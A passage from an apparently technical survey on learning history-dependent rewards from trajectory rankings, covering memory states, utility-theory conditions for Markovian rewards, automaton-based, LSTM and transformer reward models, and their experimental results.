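A reward that can differ from step to step can rank (*K*, *T*) above the other three sequences. If the agent earns 1 for *K* at the first step and 1 for *T* at the second, (*K*, *T*) has the highest return, 2. But (*K*, *K*) and (*T*, *T*) have a return of 1 and (*T*, *K*) has 0, although all three are equally worthless. No reward of this kind can rank (*K*, *T*) first and give the other three equal returns. The returns of (*K*, *T*) and (*T*, *K*) always add up to the same total as those of (*K*, *K*) and (*T*,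 *T*), because each pair contains *K* once and *T* once at each step. If three of the returns are equal, the fourth must be equal too.

### Adding a memory state

Making the reward depend on one extra bit as well as the state solves the problem. The bit is 1 if the agent visited the key at an earlier step and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when the agent is at the treasure and the bit is 1, and 0 otherwise.

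| Trajectory | True return | States with the memory bit | Return with the memory bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*K*, *T*) | 1 | (*K*, 0), (*T*, 1) | 1 |
| (*T*, *K*) | 0 | (*T*, 0), (*K*, 0) | 0 |
| (*K*, *K*) | 0 | (*K*, 0), (*K*, 1) | 0 |
| (*T*, *T*) | 0 | (*T*, 0), (*T*, 0) | 0 |

With discounting, the return of (*K*, *T*) is γ instead of 1, which is still higher than 0. The loss can now get as close to zero as we like. If the learned reward for (*T*, 1) is 4, the total loss on the three comparisons is about 0.05.

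Bacchus and colleagues prove a general version of this. They label each state with the relevant history. If the expanded MDP has the same transitions between the original states and gives the same reward along every trajectory, then its best policy is also the best policy for the original problem. They write rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, with operators such as "at some time in the past" and "at the previous step", and their algorithm builds the labels from these formulas. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes several solution methods, all of which translate such formulas into an equivalent MDP.

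How much memory the agent needs depends on the objective. One bit is enough to record whether the key has been found, however long ago that was. But if the reward depends on whether something happened exactly *n* steps ago, the label must record whether it happened at each of the last *n* steps, which can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> labels. For *n* = 10, that is up to 1,024 versions of each original state. These methods also start from a reward that somebody has written down. When there is only a ranking, something else, such as an automaton, a recurrent network or a transformer, has to determine which part of the past matters.

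The four-frame stacks that T-REX uses on Atari let the reward depend on a slightly longer stretch of history, but the same problem returns when the relevant events are further apart. Let *W* be a state in which the agent waits, and compare these two trajectories:

- *W W W K W W W T W W W*
- *W W W T W W W K W W W*

No four consecutive observations include both the key and the treasure. The two trajectories contain the same eight stacks of four in a different order, so any reward that depends only on the current stack gives them the same return. A stack of 100 frames fails in the same way if the wait is long enough.

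Snippets can also leave out the relevant history. If the player picks up the key before a snippet begins, there may be no sign of it in the snippet, and even a network with memory can't recover the information. The memory state has to come from the full trajectory.

### When does a numerical reward exist?

If a set of trajectories is finite, every pair is comparable, and the preferences contain no cycles, then we can give each trajectory a number, called its **utility**, so that the numbers reproduce the ranking. But the results of an agent's actions are often uncertain, so choosing a policy means choosing a probability distribution over trajectories. A ranking of trajectories doesn't determine which distribution is better.

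*A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with three trajectories. One policy leads to the best or the middle trajectory with equal probability. Another leads to the best with 80% probability and the worst with 20%. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, the policies have expected utilities of 3 and 3.2. If the worst trajectory's utility is −2 instead, the expected utilities are 3 and 2.8. The better policy changes even though the ranking of the trajectories stays the same.

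Drago and colleagues show that, given a complete ranking of trajectories, one policy is at least as good as another under every utility that fits the ranking if and only if, for every *n*, it is at least as likely to produce one of the *n* best trajectories. In the example, neither policy meets this condition. A reward learned by T-REX will still give one of them a higher expected return, because of gaps between trajectory returns whose sizes the ranking didn't determine.

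John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when preferences over probability distributions correspond to maximising an expected utility. Four conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if *A* is at least as good as *B* and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
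- **Independence:** mixing *A* and *B* with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that such a utility gives a reward for each step, namely the increase in utility that the step brings. The rewards along a trajectory therefore add up to its utility. In general, this reward depends on the full history. In the key-and-treasure example, it is 1 when the agent reaches the treasure with the key.

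Some objectives violate the four conditions, and remembering the full history doesn't fix this. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its average energy use under a limit. A fast plan may use too much energy on its own but be acceptable if the robot follows it half the time and a low-energy plan the other half. Mixing plans can therefore reverse a preference. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can violate both independence and continuity.

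### When is the reward Markovian?

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two continuations and put the same step *t* in front of both. The gap in utility between them may shrink by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. This factor can depend on *t* but not on the continuations. In symbols, for every history *h* that follows *t*,

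$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The treasure example violates this condition. The one-step histories *T* and *K* are both worth 0. Putting *K* in front of each gives histories worth 1 and 0, and no factor can turn a gap of 0 into a gap of 1.

This theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, unlike the proof with a constant γ above. The extra freedom matters. With rewards of 1 for *K* and 2 for *T*, a discount factor of 1 after *K* and 0 after *T*, the trajectory (*K*, *T*) has a return of 3 and the other three have a return of 2, which is exactly the right ranking. But this solution fails as soon as attempts last three steps:

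1. (*K*, *K*, *T*) is better than (*K*, *K*, *K*), so the discount after *K* can't be 0.
2. (*K*, *K*, *T*) and (*K*, *T*, *K*) are equally good, so the endings (*K*, *T*) and (*T*, *K*) must have the same value.
3. (*T*, *K*, *T*) is better than (*T*, *T*, *K*), so the ending (*K*, *T*) must have a higher value than (*T*, *K*).

The last two requirements contradict each other.

T-REX's loss has no discounting, so γ(*t*) is 1 for every step, and the gap between two continuations can't depend on what came before. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call this condition additivity. They show that if an earlier step can change the size of a preference but not its direction, a reward also needs a multiplier, which acts as the varying discount.

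*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) shows that, for tasks of a fixed length, a Markovian reward can express preferences only if they depend solely on how often each state and action occurs, with each occurrence weighted by a fixed amount for its time step. The preferences over these frequencies must also satisfy the four conditions above. Without discounting, *K* and *T* occur equally often in (*K*, *T*) and (*T*, *K*), so a Markovian reward can't distinguish the two sequences.

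These results cover preferences in general. For a particular, known environment with finitely many states, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markovian reward can express a task and, if so, construct that reward. One kind of task the paper covers is a partial ranking of trajectories of equal length, which is close to the data T-REX uses.

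Drago and colleagues also measure how badly the best Markovian reward fits. They scale utilities so that the worst trajectory has 0 and the best has 1. They then choose a utility that matches the ranking and a Markovian reward, which can change from step to step, so that the reward's returns are as close as possible to the utilities. The sum of squared differences that remains, η\*, is zero exactly when a Markovian reward fits the ranking. For a complete ranking, the loss in expected utility from using the best-fitting reward is at most 2√η\*.

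For the key and the treasure, η\* is 0.25. The best-fitting reward gives (*K*, *T*) a return of 0.75, (*K*, *K*) and (*T*, *T*) 0.25 each, and (*T*, *K*) −0.25. An agent that controls both steps still correctly chooses (*K*, *T*), which has the highest return. But suppose it must choose between a certain (*K*, *K*) and a gamble with a 40% chance of (*K*, *T*) and a 60% chance of (*T*, *K*). The gamble's expected learned return is 0.15, less than the 0.25 for (*K*, *K*), so the agent chooses (*K*, *K*) and gives up a 40% chance of the treasure. The bound of 2√0.25 = 1 is uninformative here because it equals the full difference between the best and worst outcomes. The calculation also uses one variable for every possible trajectory, and two states and 50 steps give about 10<sup>15</sup> trajectories.

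All these results depend on how one defines a preference for a policy. Bowling and colleagues assume that a person prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, they always prefer the histories it produces. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this a natural choice but one of many, and consider the alternatives largely unexplored. One example they mention is the goal of keeping a total within a range, which researchers have handled by extending the state.

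### Trajectories that nobody can compare

Completeness rules out the common answer "I can't say which is better." Suppose a passenger gives that answer about two taxi rides, one fast and jerky, the other slow and smooth. Giving both rides the same utility doesn't capture the answer. A third ride that is as jerky as the first but a minute faster is clearly better than the first, so it would also have to be better than the smooth ride, yet the passenger may still be unable to say whether it is.

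Expressing a goal as a reward requires that any two outcomes can be ranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the restrictions that people accept, often without noticing, when they use rewards. T-REX has the same restriction, so its learned reward ranks even the pairs of Atari videos that most workers marked "Not Sure".

Drago and colleagues represent such preferences with several numbers per trajectory. One trajectory is better than another if it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. The fast ride and the smooth ride are each higher on one number, so neither is better. The three scores for walking robots in *MAPL* (speed, stability and smoothness) could be compared this way, but *MAPL* adds them up with fixed weights, which makes every pair comparable.

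For a finite set of trajectories, such a representation always exists. The fewest numbers it can use is called the order dimension of the preferences. Drago and colleagues show that constructing a utility with that few numbers is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. They also give a faster method that uses as many numbers as there are trajectories in the largest group where no two are comparable, which may be more than necessary.

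### Optimal behaviour without a reward

An optimal policy can exist even when no reward expresses the preferences. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this for finite-length tasks with finitely many observations and actions. They call a policy optimal if, after every history that can occur, its results are at least as good as those of any other policy. The environment may depend on the full history, but the preferences must be complete, so the result doesn't cover cases where some trajectories can't be compared.

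Their theorem requires only completeness, transitivity and **consistency**, not continuity. Consistency means that if *B* is at least as good as *A*, then *B* mixed with some *C* is at least as good as *A* mixed with *C* in the same proportion. This is weaker than independence, because mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie.

Suppose a robot should minimise the risk of injuring someone and use speed only to break ties. Under any single utility that gives weight to both, a faster result would justify a small enough increase in the risk of injury. These preferences therefore violate continuity, so no reward can express them, even one that depends on the full history. The best policy is still easy to define as the fastest of those with the lowest risk. In a given finite environment, a reward with a heavy enough penalty for injuries may lead to the same policy, but it would rank some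 other outcomes wrongly.

A complete and transitive ranking does not guarantee that some policy is optimal at every point in a task. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a task in which a certain action is good if the agent is sure to have made a particular observation, and bad otherwise. At the start, the observation is still uncertain, so the best plan avoids the action throughout. Once the agent has made the observation, the action becomes the better choice, so no policy is optimal both before and after the observation.

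They also determine when an agent with limited memory can behave optimally. For every group of equally long histories that the agent can't tell apart, at least one action must be optimal after all of them. In a corridor with the key at one end and the treasure at the other, an agent in the middle should go one way if it has the key and the other way if it doesn't. If it sees only its position, it can't behave optimally in both cases, even when the reward is correct. The memory bit therefore has to be part of the agent's input as well as the reward network's.

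## How are history-dependent rewards learned and used to train an agent?

Methods differ in how they obtain a memory state. In *RLAF*, a person describes the task as an automaton, and the automaton's current state serves as the memory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains a recurrent network that builds up its own memory over the course of a trajectory. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer that computes each reward from the last 100 steps.

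With any of these methods, the policy as well as the reward network may need the memory, as in the corridor with the key and the treasure.

### An automaton written in advance

A **deterministic finite automaton** has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a rule δ that gives the next state for each event. The task is complete when the automaton reaches an accepting state. In Dungeon Quest, one of the tasks in *RLAF*, the agent needs a key to open a chest that contains a sword. The three states "no key", "key" and "sword" are enough for this part of the task. Reaching the chest moves the automaton from "key" to "sword" but has no effect in "no key". A labelling function *L* lists the events that hold in each state of the environment, such as the agent being at the chest.

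The agent learns in the **product** of the environment and the automaton, where each state is a pair (*s*, *q*) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the environment moves to *s′*, the automaton moves to

$$q' = \delta(q, L(s')).$$

The product of the environment and the automaton can have many more states than the environment alone. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 squares, so an automaton with five states would give up to 245 pairs of square and automaton state. The reward network and the policy both receive the pair, so both can use the history that the automaton state records.

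A **reward machine** is an automaton with a reward attached to each transition. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding the machine's exact state to the agent's observations makes the problem Markovian. But the designer still has to choose the reward values. In *RLAF*, the automaton only ranks trajectories, and a network learns the reward values from the ranking.

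The ranking comes from a score:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\, d(\tau).$$

*N<sub>s</sub>* is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and *d* is the distance from its final position to the next subgoal. The weight *w<sub>s</sub>* is much larger than *w<sub>d</sub>*. With weights of 100 and 1, for example, a trajectory that collects the key scores 95 if it ends 5 squares from the next subgoal and 98 if it ends 2 squares away. A trajectory that ends next to the key without taking it scores −1. The agent never receives these scores as rewards. Only their order matters, so replacing 100 with 1,000 would make no difference.

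To fit the reward, the researchers use a margin loss instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair, let τ<sub>p</sub> be the preferred trajectory and τ<sub>n</sub> the other one:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(\tau_p, \tau_n)} \max\left(0,\; m - \left(\hat R_\theta(\tau_p) - \hat R_\theta(\tau_n)\right)\right).$$

*R̂<sub>θ</sub>* is the discounted sum of the learned rewards, and *m* is the margin by which the better trajectory's sum should exceed the other's. With *m* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7, and a lead of 1 or more gives a loss of zero. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss stops pushing the two returns apart once the lead reaches the margin.

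The method has two variants. The static variant collects trajectories from an agent that acts at random, fits the reward once and then trains the policy. This is close to T-REX, except that the automaton supplies the ranking. But a random agent rarely gets far in a task with several ordered steps, so its trajectories contain few examples of the later steps. The dynamic variant repeatedly collects trajectories from the current policy, ranks them, refits the reward and improves the policy. As the agent gets further, the ranking covers more of the task.

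### Results with the automaton

The researchers tested six tasks:

| Task | Environment | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest | 5 × 5 grid | gather wood, stone and iron in order, then craft a sword |
| Dungeon Quest | 7 × 7 grid | collect a key, a sword and a shield, then defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman | 6 × 6 grid | alternate between collecting wood and making tools, then go home with three tools |
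| Building Bridge | 8 × 8 grid | collect wood and iron in either order, then build a bridge |
| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions on hilly ground | collect three items in order and return to base on limited energy |
| Warehouse Robotics | 6 × 8 area, state of 12 numbers | fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, then pick up and deliver an item |

They compared the two variants with several alternatives. One agent had a hand-crafted reward: 3 for each subgoal reached in the right order, −1 for one out of order, 9 for reaching the final goal after all the others, −3 for reaching it too early, and −0.1 per step. Another used a reward machine. A third followed LPOPL, which derives rewards from a temporal logic formula. The main measure was reward per cumulative step, which reflects both how quickly an agent learns and how well it eventually performs.

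The dynamic variant did best in two of the four grid worlds after enough training, and both variants were competitive in the other two. Both beat all the alternatives in the mountain and warehouse tasks. The static variant needed fewer steps per episode early in training but stopped improving sooner. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the grids with continuous planes. They present these results as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

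The reward machine is the most informative comparison because its agent also learns on pairs of environment and automaton states, so the two approaches have the same memory and differ only in the reward. But the paper describes this baseline's reward inconsistently. In the main text, the agent receives 1 for each correct transition, while in an appendix it receives 5, plus a penalty of 1 for subgoals out of order and a bonus of 10 at the end. The argument for learning the reward is that such values are hard to choose, so the result may depend on which values the agent received.

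The description of LPOPL is also inconsistent. The text says that the potential used for reward shaping should be higher in automaton states closer to completion, but the printed formula sets it to the number of transitions still needed. Moving from three remaining transitions to two would then add 2γ − 3, or about −1, to the reward, so the agent would be penalized for making progress. This may only be a misprint, but if the code matches the formula, the shaping put the baseline at a disadvantage.

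The mountain and warehouse tasks are also weak tests of memory. The environment state records which of the three items the agent has collected in the mountain task, and it includes completion flags for four of the subtasks in the warehouse task. Success on these tasks is therefore evidence that automaton rankings can produce a useful reward, but the agent might have succeeded without the automaton's state.

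The researchers also tried to transfer knowledge from small environments to larger ones. They trained a teacher agent in each original grid and averaged the values it assigned to each automaton transition. To score a trajectory in the larger grid, they added up the values of its transitions, alongside the subgoal count and distance. Student agents that used this information learned faster than those that didn't on grids of up to 20 × 20.

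The transition scores in Dungeon Quest were tested by starting 50 new attempts from the end of each of 200 partial trajectories. Of the attempts that started from trajectories with above-median scores, 94% completed the task, compared with 73% of the rest. The score is a reasonable guide to how promising a position is. However, it comes from a teacher agent that had already learned a simpler version of the task, so this kind of ranking requires a reward to train the teacher.

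### What the near-optimality theorem assumes

*RLAF* includes a theorem that the trained policy is close to the best one. Let *V*(π) be the expected true return of a policy π. For the learned policy π̂, with high probability,

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi V(\pi) - (\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_t).$$

The theorem assumes a finite product of environment and automaton, a reward network that can express the ranking, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also assumes that minimising the margin loss on enough pairs keeps the learned return within ε<sub>r</sub> of the true return on most trajectories, with ε<sub>t</sub> accounting for the exceptions.

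A ranking can't establish that last assumption, because it doesn't determine the gaps between returns. Suppose three trajectories have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and the learned returns are 0, 9 and 10. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero, but the learned return of the middle trajectory is wrong by 8. An agent choosing between uncertain outcomes may therefore pick the worse policy. More comparisons would not help, since all of them already agree with the learned reward. Multiplying every learned reward by 100 would also leave the loss at zero while making the errors far larger.

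The order is enough if nothing in the environment is random and the learned reward ranks every possible trajectory correctly. The trajectory with the highest learned return then also has the highest true return, and the agent can produce it. That may be why the method works in small grid worlds even though the theorem's assumption is too strong. The proof has a second gap, because the assumption covers trajectories like those in the training pairs, but the conclusion depends on the trajectories that the trained agent produces.

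### A recurrent network that learns its own memory

With an automaton, somebody has to know in advance which events matter. Early and colleagues learn this from data. They assume that the person who judges a trajectory watches it from start to finish and carries along some hidden information *h*, which affects how they judge each step:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

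*G* is the person's overall judgement of the trajectory. As in the automaton, δ is a rule for updating the memory, but now both δ and *R* are unknown. The researchers learned them together with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that updates a list of numbers at each step and uses gates to control what it keeps. They limited the list to two numbers.

Of the three designs tested, one predicts the return so far at each step and takes the increase as that step's reward. Another computes the reward directly from the memory. The third, which worked best overall, computes the reward from the memory and the current step's features, so the memory only has to store the past.

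While an agent trains on the learned reward, the LSTM updates its memory at each step, computes the reward and passes both to the agent. The agent appends the two memory numbers to the environment's state, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can treat the problem as Markovian.

### Five tasks that need memory

Four of the tasks take place in a square in which the agent sees only its own position. It has 100 steps to collect reward in a treasure zone:

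- In Timer, each step in the zone earns −1 during the first 50 steps and 1 after that.
- In Moving, the zone moves from side to side.
- In Key, the zone gives no reward until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
- In Charger, the reward per step depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone. Each step there adds 0.02, up to a maximum of 1.

The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. Here it must stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

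For comparison, the researchers fitted a memoryless network, which scores each step separately like T-REX. It predicted returns very poorly, with an average squared error of 7.8 on Key, compared with 0.4 for the best design. The design that predicts the return so far had a slightly lower error on returns than the best design, but its errors on individual rewards were about ten times as large. Even a network with the memory it needs can therefore predict returns accurately but rewards for each step poorly.

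The clearest evidence that the policy also needs the memory comes from comparing two groups of agents trained on the true reward. One group also received the true hidden information, such as whether the agent had the key. The other saw only the environment's state and performed poorly. Both groups had the same reward, so the missing memory must explain the difference. Agents trained with the best LSTM design performed nearly as well as the first group on most tasks.

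On Timer and Lunar Lander, they did better. In Lunar Lander, they earned a return of around 200 from hovering, while agents trained with the other two designs almost never hovered. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory is easier for an agent to use than the true one, and that some errors in the learned reward may happen to guide the agent towards the goal.

Input scale may be part of the explanation. In Timer, the true memory is a count of steps up to 100, and in Lunar Lander it is a count up to 50. The agent received this number alongside coordinates that are mostly around 1 or less, which can make a neural network harder to train. The LSTM's memory always lies between −1 and 1. In the other three tasks, the true memory was already on a small scale, and the learned memory had no advantage.

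The Lunar Lander results also relied on knowledge of the true reward. The training trajectories came from agents trained on it, and the researchers designed the network to favour positive predictions because they knew the true reward is never negative. Many of the networks still got stuck early in training, so the reported prediction errors come from the best five of ten. The researchers chose those five by their accuracy on the true rewards of individual steps, although a practitioner could have spotted most of the failures from their large errors in predicted return.

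### From numerical returns to rankings

Early and colleagues labelled each trajectory with its true return instead of using rankings, and minimised the squared difference between the true and predicted returns. They chose this approach because it is simple and informative, but acknowledge that people find comparisons easier to give.

Switching to rankings requires changing only the loss. The network still adds up its rewards along each trajectory, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the totals of two trajectories, as in T-REX. The gradient passes through the rewards and back through the memory, so the network can learn from comparisons what to store. For example, if players who took the key before the treasure rank above players who took the treasure first, the loss falls once the memory distinguishes the two orders.

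Comparisons carry less information than numerical labels, though. A label of 40 in the Key task means that the agent spent 40 steps in the treasure zone after collecting the key, while a comparison shows only that this attempt was better than another. Training on the labels with squared error also fixes the scale and zero point of the return, which rankings do not determine.

Human labels would also be noisier, which Early and colleagues imitated by swapping the labels of randomly chosen trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the best LSTM design did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels. People also make systematic errors. The researchers point to the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. A network with memory can learn this bias from the labels, and an agent trained on its rewards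 would then aim for one impressive moment and a strong finish. The researchers leave open whether an agent should serve such preferences or correct for them.

### A transformer that weighs each moment

Kim and colleagues also drop the assumption that every moment counts equally in a person's judgement. Their model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a weighted sum of the rewards in a snippet of *H* steps:

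$$S(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t.$$

The reward *r̂<sub>t</sub>* depends on the snippet's steps up to *t*. The weight *w<sub>t</sub>* depends on the whole snippet, including steps after *t*, and the weights sum to 1. If all the weights were equal and each reward depended only on the current step, the model would match the usual one up to a constant factor.

A transformer computes both the rewards and the weights. Its first part gathers information for each step from that step and earlier ones. The final layer turns this information into a reward for each step, then compares all the steps with one another to produce the weights. The transformer processes the whole snippet of 100 steps, or about three seconds, instead of updating a memory at each step as an LSTM does.

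During training, the transformer receives the agent's last 100 steps and returns the reward for the latest one. Earlier events can't affect the reward directly. Stacked frames in Atari have the same limit.

The agent also doesn't receive the weights, so it maximises a slightly different quantity from the one used to fit the model. Suppose one snippet has rewards of 4 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for a weighted sum of 3.6. Another has two rewards of 3, so its weighted sum is 3 for any weights that add up to 1. The model ranks the first snippet higher, but an agent that adds up the unweighted rewards gets 4 from the first and 6 from the second, so it ranks the second higher.

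### Results with human labels

Kim and colleagues compared three reward models trained on the same human comparisons: a memoryless network, the LSTM design of Early and colleagues with a pairwise loss, and the transformer. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, judging between 100 and 1,000 pairs of snippets for each dataset. This took ten minutes or less for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. The agents then learned from recorded trajectories without further interaction with the environment.

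| Tasks | Memoryless reward | LSTM reward | Transformer reward | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Running robots | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

Each figure is an average over four datasets and eight training runs. For the arm, it is the percentage of successful attempts. For the other tasks, 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

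The transformer did best in all three groups, but its advantage was less consistent than it appears in the table. On the running robots, most of its lead over the memoryless reward comes from one dataset, where agents scored 85 with the transformer's reward and 12 with the memoryless one. On the other three datasets, the transformer's results ranged from 11 points ahead to 1 point behind.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from memory. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels generated from each task's own reward, which doesn't depend on history, so a memoryless network can represent it exactly. Yet the maze scores were 26 with the memoryless network and 50 with the transformer, almost as large a gap as with human labels. The researchers suggest that access to the past helps the transformer produce a reward that is easier to learn from. If so, better results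 on the maze don't show that the human judgements depended on history.

A backflip experiment gives more direct evidence. With a history-dependent reward learned from 300 human comparisons, a one-legged robot learned to turn over twice in each jump, which an agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn. Kim and colleagues explain that the reward has to account for how many times the robot has already turned.

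### What does the policy see?

In the main experiments, the policy received only the current state, even when the reward depended on the last 100 steps. By contrast, Early and colleagues' agents failed without memory, probably because the tasks differed. A robot's position, posture and speed contain most of what it needs to decide how to keep running, but in the Key task, the current position isn't enough to determine the right direction.

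In an appendix, Kim and colleagues gave the policy a little history by adding the previous step's learned reward to its input, but performance got worse. With the transformer's reward, the average score fell from 49 to 38 in the maze and from 84 to 77 on the running robots. They suspect that the learning algorithm, whose settings they had not changed, was tuned for problems without memory.

This experiment doesn't show that a policy can do without memory, because a single past reward is a poor summary of 100 steps. If the robot had collected a key earlier, the previous reward might not reflect that. A fairer test would give the policy the transformer's internal representation of the past, or a memory of its own. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to train such a memory together with the policy to increase the reward. In contrast, Early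 and colleagues train their LSTM's memory on the labelled trajectories and don't adapt it to the agent's needs.

### Later tests of transformer rewards

More recent comparisons use labels from crowds of annotators, who are less consistent than researchers who know the tasks. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, argue that fitting a reward to judgements of whole snippets mixes in information unrelated to the individual steps. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, to estimate whether each state-action pair resembles those in preferred snippets. Their reward depends only on the current step, yet they report better results than with either memoryless networks or transformers on simulated running robots and robot hands. They took the scores for these alternatives from an earlier study rather than rerunning them. Still, the result suggests that on these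 tasks, the type of model can matter more than whether it uses past steps.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, found more support for memory. They compared a memoryless reward with PrefMMT, a successor to Preference Transformer that processes states and actions in separate streams, and with their own extension of PrefMMT, which combines four reward models to allow for annotators who judge by different standards. The extension had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, but no method was best on every task. Memoryless rewards did clearly worse on recordings that ranged from nearly random to nearly expert behaviour. Yuan and colleagues explain that a burst of speed may look good on its own but lead to a fall, and a reward for single steps can't account for this.

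*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still describes a memoryless network as the standard reward model and mentions Preference Transformer as an alternative. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) point out that Preference Transformer still needs hundreds of human labels for each new task.

### What each method needs, and how readable its memory is

| | Supplied in advance | Training data | Learned or supplied memory |
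|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton (*RLAF*) | the automaton, a detector for its events, a distance measure | the agent's own trajectories, ranked automatically | named stages of the task |
| LSTM (Early and colleagues) | the number of memory values | 5,000 to 9,762 trajectories with numerical returns | two numbers that a person can plot |
| Transformer (Kim and colleagues) | the length of the snippet | 100 to 1,000 human comparisons per dataset | no separate memory, but a weight for each moment |

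The automaton is the easiest to check because anyone can see which stage the agent has reached. But its ranking contains only the information the designer put into the automaton and the score. The designer doesn't have to set rewards but still has to work out what the task requires. That work grows quickly when subtasks depend on one another in complicated ways, since the number of automaton states can increase exponentially.

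The LSTM's memory is readable partly because the researchers limited it to two numbers. When they plotted these numbers for the Key task, the points formed separate groups for "key" and "no key", each further divided by where the agent had started, which doesn't affect the reward. In Timer, the points lay along a curve that followed the passage of time. The researchers also wrote test trajectories, such as one that moves in and out of the charging zone, and checked that the memory changed at the right moments. However, interpreting the plots required knowing the true hidden information, and the memory would be much harder to inspect if a task needed 50 numbers.

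The transformer's weights show which moments affected a judgement. In the maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. They don't show what the network retained about those moments or whether it would still use that information later.

Other researchers have tried to get a readable automaton without writing it by hand. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) comes closest to learning one from rankings. In its algorithm, a teacher judges which of two sequences is better and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Ordinary raters can make the first kind of judgement, but the second requires somebody who can recognise the right automaton.

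*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) instead searches for reward machines consistent with how an agent acts after different histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the method queries only those likely to rule out the most candidate machines. A well-chosen pair of histories can eliminate half of the candidates.

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the events and the automaton from observations, including images, and pass the automaton's state to the policy. They assign a probability to each automaton state, which lets them train the automaton by gradient descent. In navigation tasks with ordered goals, their agents generally learned better than agents with recurrent networks, especially when the task also included places to avoid. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5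 made little difference, so the designer doesn't need to know the right number. However, the researchers supplied the correct number of event types. The method also learns from numerical rewards at each step, which a ranking of trajectories doesn't provide.

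## How does the learned reward compare with one written by hand?

Papers on reward learning usually compare the learned reward with the benchmark's own reward. People wrote that reward by hand, but it also defines success on the benchmark, so no other reward can have a better optimum. Someone with a new task would have to write a reward themselves, and the first attempt is often wrong. A learned reward can therefore be worse than the benchmark's and still better than what a person would write for a new task.

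### Scores under the true reward

Brown and colleagues also trained agents with PPO on the true reward. The table compares the distances these agents travelled with those of T-REX agents that learned from the largest set of demonstrations for each robot.

| Robot | PPO on the true reward (metres) | T-REX (metres) | T-REX as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 199.1 | 143.4 | 72% |
| Hopper | 15.9 | 15.8 | 99% |
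| Ant | 182.2 | 7.3 | 4% |

The learned reward worked as well as the true one on Hopper but was almost useless on Ant. T-REX also benefited somewhat from the hand-written control penalty.

Sestini and colleagues ran a larger comparison with TROFI, their method for agents that learn only from recordings. They used 12 datasets, four for each of three running robots, from D4RL, a public collection of recorded trajectories. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" from that agent's earlier training, and "expert" from a fully trained agent. "Medium-expert" combines the medium and expert recordings. The researchers ran the same learning algorithm with the learned reward, the true reward and a constant reward. Each score in the table is an average over the three robots, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an expert.

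| Recordings | Imitation | Constant reward | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 26 | 38 | 71 | 64 |
| Medium-replay | 21 | 27 | 61 | 62 |
| Medium-expert | 56 | 40 | 101 | 99 |
| Expert | 91 | 40 | 106 | 106 |

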